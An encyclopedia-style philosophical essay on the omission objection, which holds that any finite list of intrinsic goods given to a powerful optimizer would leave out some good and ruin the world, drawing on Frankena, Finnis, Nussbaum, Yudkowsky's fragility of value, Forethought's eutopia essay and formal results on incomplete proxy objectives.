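# The omission objection to finite lists of intrinsic goods

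## What is the omission objection?

The omission objection is an argument in the theory of value against the idea that someone could list the things that are good in themselves, give the list to a powerful agent as its goal, and get a good world. According to the objection, any such list leaves something out, and an agent powerful enough to rebuild the world around the list would leave the world badly short of whatever was missing from it.

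Suppose the list has seven entries: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. A very powerful machine finds the day that scores highest on all seven for each person. One woman wakes in perfect health, follows a beautiful proof, plays music with friends she loves, makes a hard decision well, and spends the evening thinking about where the universe came from. Overnight the machine clears her memory and starts the same day again. It does this for everybody, forever, because no other day scores higher. People have plenty of every good on the list, but nothing new ever happens to them. LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, a wiki article from an online community that discusses rationality and AI, contains the basic idea of this case in describing a future with every human value except novelty, where people might replay one best experience for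 eternity.

The woman does not miss anything, since she remembers no earlier day. We see the loss from outside. In other cases the inhabitants would feel it too.

Something is an intrinsic good if it is good in itself, apart from what it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates this with a chain of questions that starts with why it is good to help people in need. The answer is that it satisfies their needs, and that is good perhaps because it gives them pleasure. Eventually the only answer left is that the thing just is good, and that thing is an intrinsic good. Everything before it in the chain is good only derivatively.

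Monists hold that there is only one kind of intrinsic good. The best-known monists are hedonists, who hold that it is pleasure. Pluralists hold that there are several kinds, which reduce neither to one another nor to some higher value (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Value Pluralism*). Pluralists about what makes a person's life go well usually hold an objective list theory, on which several things are good for a person whether or not the person wants them. What makes a life go well is a slightly different question from what makes the world good, since a villain's health may be good for the villain without making the world any better.

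A list names a finite number of goods of either sort. An optimizer is an agent or process, such as a very capable AI system, that pushes the world towards whatever scores highest on its objective. An omitted good is one that matters but does not appear in that objective.

### Why pluralists turned to lists

Philosophers proposed lists of intrinsic goods to remedy the failures of single-principle theories. If pleasure is the only intrinsic good, then a world containing nothing but pleasure is better than a world with slightly less pleasure that also has knowledge, love, moral qualities and the enjoyment of beauty. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out this consequence and thought it absurd.

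Hedonists can reply that anyone who maximized pleasure would keep love and knowledge, because they are among the best sources of pleasure. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article edited by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and separate from the LessWrong page of the same name, explains why this reply fails against a strong optimizer. A little more freedom often makes a person a little happier, so a happiness maximizer that can make only small changes to the world may well promote freedom. A much more powerful one would promote freedom only if that were the best available way to produce happiness, and it almost certainly isn't. Creating a huge number of brains set to maximum happiness would produce more happiness without involving freedom.

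Listing freedom as an end in itself gives the optimizer a reason to keep it even when something else would produce happiness more efficiently. But this protects only the goods that are listed. The optimizer treats any good left off the list as it treated freedom before, keeping it while it is useful and dropping it when something else works better.

### Three lists

In his textbook *Ethics* (second edition, 1973), the American philosopher William Frankena compiled one of the broadest lists. Its eighteen lines collect the candidates that philosophers consider when they ask what is worth wanting for its own sake. The list starts with life, activity and consciousness, then strength and health, followed by pleasures and satisfactions, happiness, contentment, beatitude, "etc." It includes truth, knowledge, true opinion, understanding and wisdom, as well as beauty, harmony and proportion in the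 things people contemplate, and aesthetic experience. The moral and social entries are virtue, love, friendship, affection, cooperation, and justice in the distribution of goods and evils. The rest mostly concern a person's own life: harmony and proportion in it, achievement and power, self-expression, freedom, security and peace, novelty and adventure. The list ends with reputation, honor and esteem, followed by a second "etc."

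The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that almost any philosopher who has asked what has intrinsic value will find an answer somewhere on Frankena's list. It also notes that the list conspicuously omits the value many people now see in wilderness and animal species, but adds that Frankena might reply that existing entries cover these implicitly. He treated religion this way, placing communion with God under knowledge and love. The reply is harder to make for wilderness, because Frankena kept all the candidates only on the understanding that the experience of them is what is good in itself. He held, for example, that knowing the truth has intrinsic value, rather than truth alone. On this reading, a forest that nobody ever sees has no place on the list because nobody experiences it.

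The legal philosopher John Finnis published a much shorter list in 1980. Its seven basic goods are the ones the machine maximized in the case of the repeated day. *Can Natural Law Provide an Adequate Account of Normativity?* (Cordeiro Rodrigues, 2016) explains what each covers. Life includes every aspect of vitality. Knowledge is the preference for truth over falsehood, and play is any performance worth doing for itself. Aesthetic experience is the appreciation of beauty. Friendship, or sociability, means acting for a friend's well-being. Practical reasonableness means using one's own intelligence to deal with the problems of living, and religion is inquiry into ultimate ends. Finnis ranks none of these goods above the others and treats every other value as a way of pursuing one or more of them. Critics have objected that the list omits pleasure, which hedonists consider the only good.

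Martha Nussbaum's list is of a different kind, because its entries are capabilities: real opportunities to do or be something, as opposed to actually doing or being it. Nussbaum borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving both go without food, but only the one who is fasting could eat. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, names ten:

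- life, of normal human length
- bodily health, including nourishment and shelter
- bodily integrity, which covers free movement, safety from assault, and choice in sex and reproduction
- senses, imagination and thought, informed by an adequate education
- emotions, including love, grief and justified anger
- practical reason, the ability to form a conception of the good and plan a life
- affiliation, both living with others and having standing as their equal
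- other species, the ability to live with concern for animals, plants and nature
- play
- control over one's environment, political and material

Nussbaum holds that a just government must bring every citizen above a threshold in all ten capabilities, and that a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Finnis believes his seven goods cover all the basic purposes of human action, whereas Nussbaum calls her list a proposal.

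### How Frankena's list reached writing on AI

Frankena's is the list that AI writers took up. Yudkowsky's conference paper *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) includes Frankena's *Ethics* among its nine references. The Arbital article quotes the list in full as an aid to intuition, and in June 2016 Yudkowsky edited a separate page for it, *William Frankena's list of terminal values*.

The Arbital article uses the list to support complexity of value, the thesis that no short specification captures what people value. The entries do not seem to reduce to one another, and many of the terms seem to lack a simple definition that would separate their valuable forms from their worthless ones. An AI that had to do right without learning anything more from humans would therefore need far more information built into its goals than a page of computer code could hold.

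The older LessWrong wiki page quotes the same list for the same purpose and does not discuss its wording. A later version adds that the "etc." at the end is "the tricky part", because a great many values may be missing. This remark changes what the list is evidence for. Yudkowsky had used Frankena's list against monists, who want a single principle where the list has eighteen lines of candidates. If the "etc." stands for many more values, eighteen lines are also too few, and pluralists have the same problem as monists. Yudkowsky was not proposing the list as a goal, and his post *What I Think, If Not Why* rejects the idea of an AI that values "a bag of things that the programmers think are good ideas".

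### The argument

Set out in steps, the objection to a list L is this:

1. L omits some good G.
2. Optimizing the goods on L drives G to a very low level.
3. A world with very little G loses much or most of its value.
4. So optimizing L loses much or most of the value the world could have had.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep L as an objective has to deny one of them. There is some room to do so, because a single good has to make all three premises true. No list of intrinsic goods includes the ability to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head, which is Nussbaum's example of an ability that is harmless but not very important. A strong optimizer might well eliminate it, but the loss would be tiny. Premise 3 needs a good whose absence ruins a world that is otherwise full of good things. The claim that there are such goods is a version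 of what AI writers call fragility of value, the thesis that a small error in specifying value can lose most of the value of the result. Premise 2 can also fail. If someone left strength off a list but kept health on it, the optimizer would probably still produce a fair amount of strength.

Novelty is a decent candidate for G against Finnis and Nussbaum, since neither lists it, but it is useless against Frankena, who does. The objection is therefore that each list misses some good or other, not that all of them miss the same one. A critic may need a new example for each list, so premise 1 is hard to prove in general, though it is easy to illustrate.

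Premise 1 also presupposes a fair amount of pluralism, because L would not omit G if G reduced to something already on L. A hedonist therefore cannot raise the objection against a list that includes pleasure. A pluralist who wants to resist the objection will try to show that G falls under an item already on L, as Frankena did with communion with God.

A world can also disappoint when no entry is missing, because an optimizer may produce a hollow instance of a listed good, one that meets the description but lacks what made the good worth having. In an example on Arbital, a person explains "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe filled with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and after more correction a human living in a simulation, whose friends may be hallucinations.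 Each proposal fits the description given so far. Frankena had hollow forms of knowledge and power in mind when he called them "valueless in themselves" unless someone experiences them with enjoyment or satisfaction. The repeated day may be another example. A defender of Finnis could say that a woman who forgets everything each night has no real knowledge and is not really running her life, so the machine has not delivered the seven goods at all. Hollowness can often be redescribed as omission, by saying that the entry for happiness or knowledge left out a condition. The entry can then be reworded, though the new wording may also leave something out.

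A further difficulty is that nobody can supply some listed goods from outside. An optimizer can give a person a finished novel but not the achievement of having written one. Similarly, it might secure all ten capabilities on Nussbaum's list for everyone, and people might then never use them. Nussbaum writes that capabilities would be "pointless and idle" if people slept all through life, and whether to use them is each person's own choice. Adding entries to the list does not help, because the good is already on it and the optimizer lacks a way to provide it.

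The omission objection concerns lists used as objectives. A gap does little harm in a list that only describes. Frankena was recording what philosophers had put forward, and a reader who notices that wilderness is absent can add it. Nussbaum's list guides action, but within limits. In *Human Rights and Human Capabilities* she offers it for political purposes and as a basis for constitutional thought, and in *Creating Capabilities* she declines to give a comprehensive account of value and leaves less central freedoms to ordinary politics. If a government secures only the ten capabilities, its citizens still supply goods the list omits. They make discoveries, protect forests and start traditions because the government has left them the time, resources and freedom to do so. A powerful optimizer with the same ten entries as its whole objective has no reason to leave them more of these than the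 entries require.

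## Would losing one good cost most of a future's value?

According to premise 3, a world with very little of some omitted good loses much or most of its value, however much it has of everything else. This isn't obviously true. If there are nineteen goods and a world has eighteen of them in abundance, it seems natural to think that the world is about eighteen nineteenths as good as it could have been.

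Yudkowsky's blog post *Value is Fragile* (2009) is the best-known argument against this thought. He imagines three minds that each have all of human value except one part. The first lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over, so it finds a single superb experience and replays it forever. The second knows which feelings people enjoy most, but not that those feelings are supposed to be about anything. It feels that it has made an important discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The third values everything people value except subjective experience, so it makes real discoveries but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he isn't sure whether this last case is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

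He concludes that omitting any one of several goods would leave the future worthless, though this isn't true of every good. In *In Praise of Boredom*, a post from the same month, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities that matter most. Losing any one of them would remove most of the future's expected value. If an alien species had evolved just these three, we might want to be friends with it. He calls drawing up such a short list "a fool's errand". But if his list is even roughly right, most of the danger comes from omitting one of a few goods, and a list that contains those few is much safer than a longer list that lacks one of them.

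The case for premise 3 here rests mainly on how readers react to the three minds. Yudkowsky writes that a full defense would take up three-quarters of his earlier posts. But much of what he summarizes from them explains why other minds would not come to share human values by themselves, which supports premise 2 more than premise 3. He offers little further argument to a reader who sees nothing wrong with replaying a wonderful experience forever.

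### Complexity without fragility

Arbital distinguishes three claims about value. Value is complex if it consists of many independent facts. It is incompressible if no simple principle generates those facts. Most long strings of data are incompressible, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings. Value is fragile if a small mistake in its description can lose most or all of it. Suppose that 1,000 bytes describe worthwhile happiness exactly. An AI that has only 950 of them might create 0% of the value instead of 95%, because the missing 50 contained the requirement that somebody be conscious.

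Something can be complex without being fragile. An encyclopedia contains a huge number of independent facts, but it is still mostly usable with one page in twenty missing. A phone number is short but fragile. In LessWrong's analogy, dialing nine digits out of ten correctly doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. So a person who has shown that value is complex still has to show that it is fragile.

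Pluralists can readily accept that value is complex, since complexity counts against monism. But if value is also fragile, Frankena's eighteen lines may be like the 950 bytes, nearly complete but missing something on which most of a future's value depends. The omission objection is the fragility thesis restated for pluralists. Someone who raises it can agree that there are many goods and still hold that a world with nearly all of them might be worth very little.

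Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks "fragile" is the wrong word for what Yudkowsky's examples illustrate. Each example removes a whole component of value, so we learn little from it about small changes. One could equally call human faces fragile because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. AI systems trained on photographs of faces almost never leave out the nose, though children drawing from memory do. Grace thinks leaving out boredom is a similar mistake, made by a person who tries to write down human values from memory.

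This is a good reply for an AI that learns its values from many examples. It doesn't defend a list of intrinsic goods, because a person makes such a list by writing values down. Frankena, Finnis and Nussbaum wrote their lists carefully, but any good they left out is missing altogether, and Grace agrees that this sort of error can be disastrous.

### Common-sense utopia

To claim that a future has lost most of its value, one needs a way to measure value. *No Easy Eutopia*, a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill (August 2025), sets human extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. "Best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between those two. Anything above 0.5 is "mostly great", and anything above 0.9 is near-best, or a "eutopia".

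This makes premise 3 harder to accept casually. If the world of the repeated day has lost more than half of the value it could have had, we should hope for a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction rather than the certainty of the repeated day. Many people who find the repeated day horrible would presumably still hesitate to prefer the toss. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that even if we should hope for the toss, we might not be entitled to make it, because there may be other reasons against gambling with people's lives.

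They then describe a "common-sense utopia", a future that seems to have nothing wrong with it. A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose among many cultures. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals suffer very little. An "easygoing liberal", who cares mainly that people get to live the lives they want, would call this future at least mostly great.

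Forethought gives several ways in which it might not be:

- It could be too small. A flourishing galaxy might be worth billions of times as much as a flourishing solar system, and the people in the solar system need not feel that anything is missing.
- It could have the wrong population. If we should add up everyone's well-being, a small population of excellent lives may forgo almost all the value available. If only lives above a certain quality add value, a vast population of mediocre lives may do so instead.
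- It could mistreat digital minds, for instance by letting people own them or switch them off. It could also give them full voting rights, after which they might outnumber humans and run everything, which would be a disaster if distinctively human values matter.
- It could be wrong about well-being. On an objective list theory, a future of machines in permanent bliss, with no autonomy or growth, may lose almost everything. If conscious experience is all that matters, a future of friendship and achievement wastes resources that could have made more bliss.
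- It could divide up space badly, by letting whoever arrives first keep it or by giving it to people who squander it. On some environmentalist views, settling other star systems at all would be the mistake.

Most of these questions have no safe option that would be great on every reasonable view. A future's inhabitants might also not notice a mistake, especially if they had engineered their own preferences to be satisfied. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that environmentalists, opponents of abortion and critics of global poverty each think we are already living through a moral catastrophe, but disagree about what it is.

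Only the question about well-being is directly about which goods are on the list. The others are mostly about how many beings there should be, which of them count, and who gets what. An optimizer could have a list of every intrinsic good and still get these wrong. Frankena's entry for just distribution would help with the last, if the optimizer understood justice. The essay therefore supports a broader worry than the omission objection, and some of its examples don't support premise 3.

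### Easygoing and fussy views

Forethought calls a moral view "fussy" if very few futures count as mostly great on it. It suggests a threshold of under 1% of futures, assuming that humanity survives and that people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. On an "easygoing" view, many more futures count as mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill first found the easygoing position intuitive, but rejected it after going through the options.

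Suppose first that value has no upper limit and grows in proportion to the resources used well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Using all the galaxies wouldn't be enough either, because the best uses of matter and energy are probably far better than the typical good use, just as the best experiences seem far better than ordinary ones. To achieve most of the possible value, a society would have to devote nearly all its resources to a few very specific purposes.

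If an upper limit on value applies to the whole universe, the view probably behaves much like the unlimited one, even though it sounds more forgiving. There are probably so many alien civilizations elsewhere that humanity can change the total only slightly, and over so small a range the value curve is nearly a straight line.

The limit could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes, and be low enough for us to get near it. Then the result depends on how one combines good and bad. One option is to put goods and bads on separate scales, each with diminishing returns, and subtract afterwards. Suppose a civilization spans 10<sup>22</sup> star systems and one part in 10<sup>22</sup> is bad, which amounts to one whole star system. If one star system of good gets you halfway to the upper limit, one star system of bad gets you halfway to the lower limit, and the future is worth less than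 0.5. Subtracting the bads from the goods before applying the limit avoids this, and it is the one clearly easygoing view that Moorhouse and MacAskill find. But suppose a future contains a million galaxies of horrors and exactly enough good galaxies to balance them. On that view, this future is no better than extinction, yet adding a single pleasant star system would make it mostly great.

They also try spreading their confidence across views. If an unlimited view gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001 and two limited views give it 0.8, the average is about 0.53, just above the line. They don't trust this average, because it assumes that the stakes are equal on all three views. The comparison methods they find most plausible give the unlimited view more weight.

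In *Better Futures*, the series to which the essay belongs, MacAskill (2025) gives figures close to his own views: a better than 80% chance that humanity survives this century, and a future worth less than 10% of the best feasible one if it does. A pluralist can find this persuasive and still doubt premise 3. A common-sense utopia that scores 0.0001 because it occupies one solar system may contain every good, but with too few people to enjoy them. It would still be wonderful in absolute terms, whereas Yudkowsky's futures are supposed to contain almost nothing worth having.

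### Multiplying and adding

The essay's simple model of how one flaw could undo everything else bears most directly on premise 3. Forethought suggests that the value of the future may be a product of fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. The model has N factors, each drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so their product averages 2<sup>−N</sup>, which shrinks quickly as N grows.

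With five factors, the mean value of the future is about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034 and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48, so the first has only about 7% of the value of the second.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also give an example with six factors: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, which sounds like a very good world, but their product is only 0.021. If the 0.03 were a 1, the product would be about 0.71, so that one factor accounts for most of the loss.

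If value is a sum of six equally weighted goods rather than a product, a world that entirely lacks one of them loses a sixth of its value. The essay counts a future as "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of a 99.99th-percentile future. About 0.6% of futures reach that threshold if value is the product of the same five random factors, and about 62% do if it is their average.

If value is an equally weighted sum, longer lists are safer. Suppose Frankena's eighteen lines cover all but one of nineteen equal goods. Omitting that one loses about 5% of the value, and most people would accept a world with the other 95%. If value is a product, eighteen goods out of nineteen may be worth no more than two, since any missing good brings the total to zero. Premise 3 could also be true of a sum if the omitted good carried more than half the weight, but a philosopher is unlikely to overlook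 such an important good.

Forethought supports the idea that value multiplies with an analogy to individual lives. Someone who has close relationships, enough money and otherwise good health, but suffers from chronic pain or severe depression, is one problem away from the best life feasible today. Yet their well-being may be much closer to that of an average life. The analogy is partly fair, because pain and depression make it harder to enjoy friends or get anything done, so the damage spreads to other goods, as it would if value multiplied. But the person's life isn't close to worthless. The analogy also involves the presence of something bad, while the omission objection is about a missing good. The essay also compares value to wealth, which seems to depend on many factors multiplying together, but wealth is valuable for what it buys rather than in itself.

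Critics have objected that the model cannot represent futures worse than extinction, because a product of positive numbers is always positive. A future in which people mistreat trillions of digital minds might well be worse than nothing. Allowing negative factors would not fix this, since two negative factors make a positive product. The factors are also unlikely to be independent, because a society wise enough to get one big question right will probably do better on the others. If all five factors always had the same value, the mean value of the future would be one sixth instead of one thirty-second. The number of factors is also arbitrary. With a hundred of them, the mean is below 10<sup>−30</sup>, and fixing any one would hardly matter, because dozens of others would still be low.

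These criticisms weaken the model as a forecast more than they weaken premise 3. The premise depends only on what happens to the total when one factor is low, not on how likely each factor is to be low. The essay's support for the premise is a plausible but unproven suggestion that value multiplies.

### Which goods multiply?

Consciousness is the clearest example of a good whose loss would remove most of a future's value. If nobody were conscious, little would seem to be left of a world full of friendship, play and knowledge. Bodies might still behave as friends do, but nobody would enjoy the friendship. Some philosophers would still assign a little value to beautiful landscapes that nobody sees.

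By contrast, losing reputation, the last good on Frankena's list, would have little effect on the value of other goods. If nobody in the future cared about being honored, people would lose something, but their friendships and discoveries would be about as good as before. The same seems true of adventure for people who have plenty of other new experiences. Losing either good seems to subtract only its own value from the total.

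Most goods are probably somewhere in between. Forethought gives a world of happy and free clones as an example of a future that falls far short for lack of diversity. That world would be poorer than one with varied people, but each clone's life is presumably well worth living, and it would be strange to call the total close to zero. A good can affect the value of all the others without its absence destroying most of that value. For example, diversity might multiply everything else by a number between 0.6 and 1, in which case losing it completely would reduce the total value by 40%.

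The goods whose loss would remove nearly all of a future's value are likely to be conditions of the other goods, so a list's defender can say that the list already included them implicitly. Finnis, for example, has no entry for consciousness, but he could reply that friendship and play are things that conscious people do, so a world without consciousness contains neither. This is a difficulty for the omission objection, because the cases that best support premise 3 are also the ones in which premise 1 is easiest to deny.

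Novelty, which Finnis and Nussbaum leave out, is a better example for the critic, because it isn't obviously a condition of anything on their lists. How much value would be lost without it depends on how one counts repetitions. If a second identical day adds nothing to the first, a million repeated days are worth only one, and nearly all the value is lost. If each repetition counts in full, as a hedonist would say, no value is lost. In the comments on *In Praise of Boredom*, the economist Robin Hanson pointed to the many people who are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and who want novelty mainly as a sign of status. Another commenter mentioned people who can play *Mario Kart* thousands of times and still enjoy it. Both examples involve far less repetition than a life spent reliving one day, but they suggest that people vary in how much repetition they can stand, and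 that for some of them repeated experiences keep much of their value.

### Would a capable agent get bored anyway?

Novelty may not need to be on the list. An agent that keeps doing the same thing risks missing something better, so a capable agent has a reason to explore, whatever its goals. It also has a reason to stay in touch with reality, because false beliefs interfere with almost any plan. If so, a capable agent would pursue novelty and contact with reality, two of Yudkowsky's three omissions, even if neither were on its list.

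*In Praise of Boredom* contains his reply. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would at first spend a lot of resources looking for better ways to make them. As the search turned up fewer improvements, it would search less and manufacture more, repeating the best method it had found. Human boredom is different because we want a steady supply of new things to learn for as long as we live, whether or not they help with anything else. We don't want this at every level. Nobody needs variety in the laws of physics, and a scientist shouldn't tire of changing her mind in response to evidence. Evolution may have given us boredom because exploring was useful, and we now care about exploring even where it isn't.

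In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a discussion of *Value is Fragile* on LessWrong, Yudkowsky thought an evolved alien species had a medium chance of sharing the human kind of boredom and a paperclip maximizer had a low one. Others were not convinced that the result would be dull. One argued that a paperclip maximizer's work could not be boring, because it would have to master artificial intelligence, fusion and taking planets apart. Another thought the dull outcome required a single agent with an overwhelming lead, since competing agents have to keep exploring.

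They may be right about the machine, but that makes little difference to the people it looks after. The machine that gives everyone the repeated day may keep inventing new mathematics to find the best possible day and new strategies to fend off rival machines, but the people who repeat the day experience none of this novelty. Similarly, the machine needs an accurate picture of the world to run it, but the people don't need to have one. A good that is useful to the optimizer will be present in the optimizer, but on an objective list theory it has to be present in people's own lives to make them better.

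One commenter went further and denied that the details of human values are worth preserving at all. The chess computer Deep Blue evaluated positions with a function of about 8,000 parts. Someone who lost all of them could still build an equally good player if they knew that the aim was to win at chess. The commenter thought human values were implementation details of the same kind. Someone in the thread replied that the parts would matter to Deep Blue if it enjoyed them for their own sake, whether or not they won games. People value love and curiosity in this way, so it would not console them that something else could serve evolution's original purpose.

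### Fragile relative to whom?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), worries that the argument for fragility proves too much. In its general form, the argument is that extreme optimization for slightly wrong values leads to a worthless outcome, which would apply to people as well as machines. People's values differ slightly too, so if one person's values shaped the whole future, the result should be close to worthless by everybody else's standards.

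Two of Yudkowsky's examples are a future of endlessly repeated bliss and one spent inside experience machines. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with one or the other. If they still thought so after careful reflection, then by Yudkowsky's values they would be no better than paperclip maximizers. Two utilitarians with slightly different conceptions of perfect pleasure would also each ruin the future for the other, and so would a person and the same person a year later, after reading a book or falling in love.

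Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and expects that many people would create a future far better than paperclips by his standards. He raises it because some part of the argument must be wrong. Perhaps all humans would agree if they reflected for long enough, but he calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Grace takes the disagreement as evidence about how much error is tolerable. Human values cover a region, and one person might end up at different points in it depending on how their reflection happened to go. On this view, handing the future to an AI whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, in expectation, than handing it to some other human.

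Nussbaum's list of goods includes concern for animals and nature, which Finnis's omits, while Finnis's includes religion, which has no separate entry in Nussbaum's. If any missing good were enough to ruin a world, each of them should expect the other's ideal world to be nearly worthless. It seems much more likely that Nussbaum would find a world of Finnis's seven goods seriously lacking but still well worth living in. A critic who claims that a particular list leaves out something without which a world would lose most of its value has to name the missing good and explain why the others are worth so little without it.

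## What happens to a good that an optimizer's list omits?

According to premise 2, optimizing the goods on a list drives an omitted good to a very low level. The usual explanation is that an omitted good, such as friendship, takes up time, energy and space that the optimizer could use for something on its list. An optimizer that doesn't care about friendship could therefore reduce it without being hostile to it.

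In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a response to Jaron Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell considered a system that optimizes a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. He wrote that it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that we may hate the result if we care about one of those variables. He compared the system to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Russell claimed only that this happens often, and several later papers investigate when it does.

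### Why the omitted good falls

This formal work starts with a model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020). The model describes the world by L numbers, called attributes, that each measure something people care about. More of any attribute makes the world better. A robot receives an objective that includes only J of them, where J is less than L.

The robot has a fixed budget of resources, and more of any attribute uses up more of the budget. Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot fall. The robot starts from the world as it is and keeps changing it to raise its score.

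Their first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle down to some final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. To see why, suppose the final state still contains some friendship, which isn't on the list. The robot could reduce friendship slightly without lowering its score, because the score doesn't depend on friendship. That would free resources to increase knowledge, which is on the list, and its score would go up. So the state wasn't final. The same reasoning applies as long as any friendship remains.

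The proof doesn't depend on how the robot works or how long the list is. If there are 100 attributes, the hundredth is no better protected by a list that includes the other 99 than by a list that includes only one of them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement quality. Total value rises at first, levels off, and then drops below where it started. The same happens if the system maximizes any other pair of the four.

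The best possible result in this example is 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. The system ends up with about 7.1 of each listed attribute and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. Omitting two of the four attributes therefore loses about 30% of the possible value, which is bad but not catastrophic.

### Can the loss be unlimited?

A second, more alarming theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell depends on a condition called compactness. The condition concerns the set of all states of the world that the budget allows and that are worth at least a given amount, say 50, ignoring the floors for now. This set is compact if it includes its own boundary and doesn't go on forever in any direction. So anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually run out of budget or end up with a world worth less than 50. The theorem requires the set to be compact whatever amount is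 chosen.

By the theorem, compactness holds exactly when every incomplete objective can do unlimited damage when optimized. Unlimited damage here means that, for any attribute the objective omits and any level of value, however low, optimizing the objective brings the world's value down to that level or lower if the attribute's floor is low enough.

Compactness is plausible if goods have diminishing returns. The more knowledge there already is, the less each further unit of resources spent on it adds, so each further sacrifice of friendship gains less. Eventually the trades become terrible, but the robot keeps making them because only knowledge is on its list.

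The floors matter a lot when the attributes are intrinsic goods. The floor of friendship is presumably no friendship at all, and novelty and play also can't fall below zero. Pleasure has an opposite, though, and agony is much worse than feeling nothing. But in the model the robot lowers an omitted attribute to save resources, and keeping someone in agony probably takes more resources than keeping nobody alive. So zero may be the effective floor for most goods, and the theorem doesn't establish how bad it is to reach zero.

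### When does optimizing a proxy make things worse?

A proxy is a simplified objective used in place of what is really valued, and a finite list of goods would be one. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the first theorem but thinks compactness is the wrong condition for deciding when proxies do harm.

He gives an example with two goods, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Neither can fall below zero, and the budget limits them to 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> ≤ 20. The value of the world is x + y. The best world has about 3.32 of each and is worth 6.64. Now suppose the proxy is x alone, perhaps because beauty is hard to measure. The optimizer gives up all the beauty to get as much happiness as it can, and finishes at about (4.25, 0), worth 4.25. Each extra unit of happiness uses twice as much of the budget as the one before, so compared with the best world,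 the optimizer has given up 3.32 units of beauty for only 0.93 more of happiness.

Whether this makes things worse depends on where the world started. A world that started at (3, 3) was worth 6 and has lost a lot, while one that started at (2, 2) was worth 4 and has gained slightly. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't guarantee that optimizing the proxy does harm. The theorem guarantees harm only if the floor is low enough, and here the floor of zero limits the damage.

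Neth argues that compactness is also too strong, because it rules out every view that sets a limit on how bad things can get. Suppose no world can be worth less than 0. Then every world that resources allow is worth at least 0. If we ignore the floors, these worlds can have less and less of everything without end, so the set of them is not compact. But someone who believes in such a limit can still think that a world without beauty is worse than a world with some.

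Neth proposes two other conditions. The weaker one, Minimal Balance, says that every best affordable world has at least one omitted good above its floor. The optimizer's final world has all the omitted goods at their floors, so if Minimal Balance is true, that world isn't one of the best. Neth defends the condition by imagining the goods as people bargaining over a fixed budget. A reasonable bargain would give something to at least one of the people who were absent from the negotiation.

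Minimal Balance can fail. In another of Neth's examples, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. The optimizer eliminates x, which is right because the same resources produce twice as much value when spent on y. The ability to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head might be a good of this kind, since a perfect world might have better uses for the time.

The stronger condition, Actual Balance, is that some omitted good is above its floor today, and every feasible world with that good at its floor is worse than today's. If this holds, optimizing the proxy must eventually leave us worse off than if we had done nothing. Neth's example is an academic department that maximizes its number of publications. Publishing more papers might justify a small drop in the significance of each, but if every paper is as insignificant as possible, no number of them will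 make up for the loss.

Minimal Balance is easy to accept for any omitted good worth worrying about. Actual Balance is a much stronger assumption when the proxy is a list of intrinsic goods. Today's world contains novelty, but also malaria, dementia and war. If Actual Balance is true of novelty, no world without novelty could be better than ours, however healthy, friendly and well-informed its people were. Some people would accept this about the world of the repeated day, but few would accept it about a world that lacked only reputation. In the two-good example, Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), which is already close to the best world, and fails at (2, 2), where there is a lot of room for improvement. An incomplete list might improve the world more if things are worse to begin with.

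Neth also defines two ways to measure the damage. Ideal proxy loss is the value of the best feasible world minus the value of the world the optimizer produces. Actual proxy loss uses the starting world in place of the best feasible one. In the two-good example, the ideal loss is about 2.40 wherever the world starts, while the actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). The ideal loss is the most value worth giving up to avoid using a proxy. If someone could measure beauty and optimize for both goods while giving up less than 2.40 in value, they should do it.

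### How much is lost?

Neither balance condition measures how large the loss is. Actual Balance depends only on how worlds rank, so it does not show whether a loss is slight or disastrous. Neth considers this reliance on ranking an advantage, since people can then accept the condition without believing that value comes in precise amounts.

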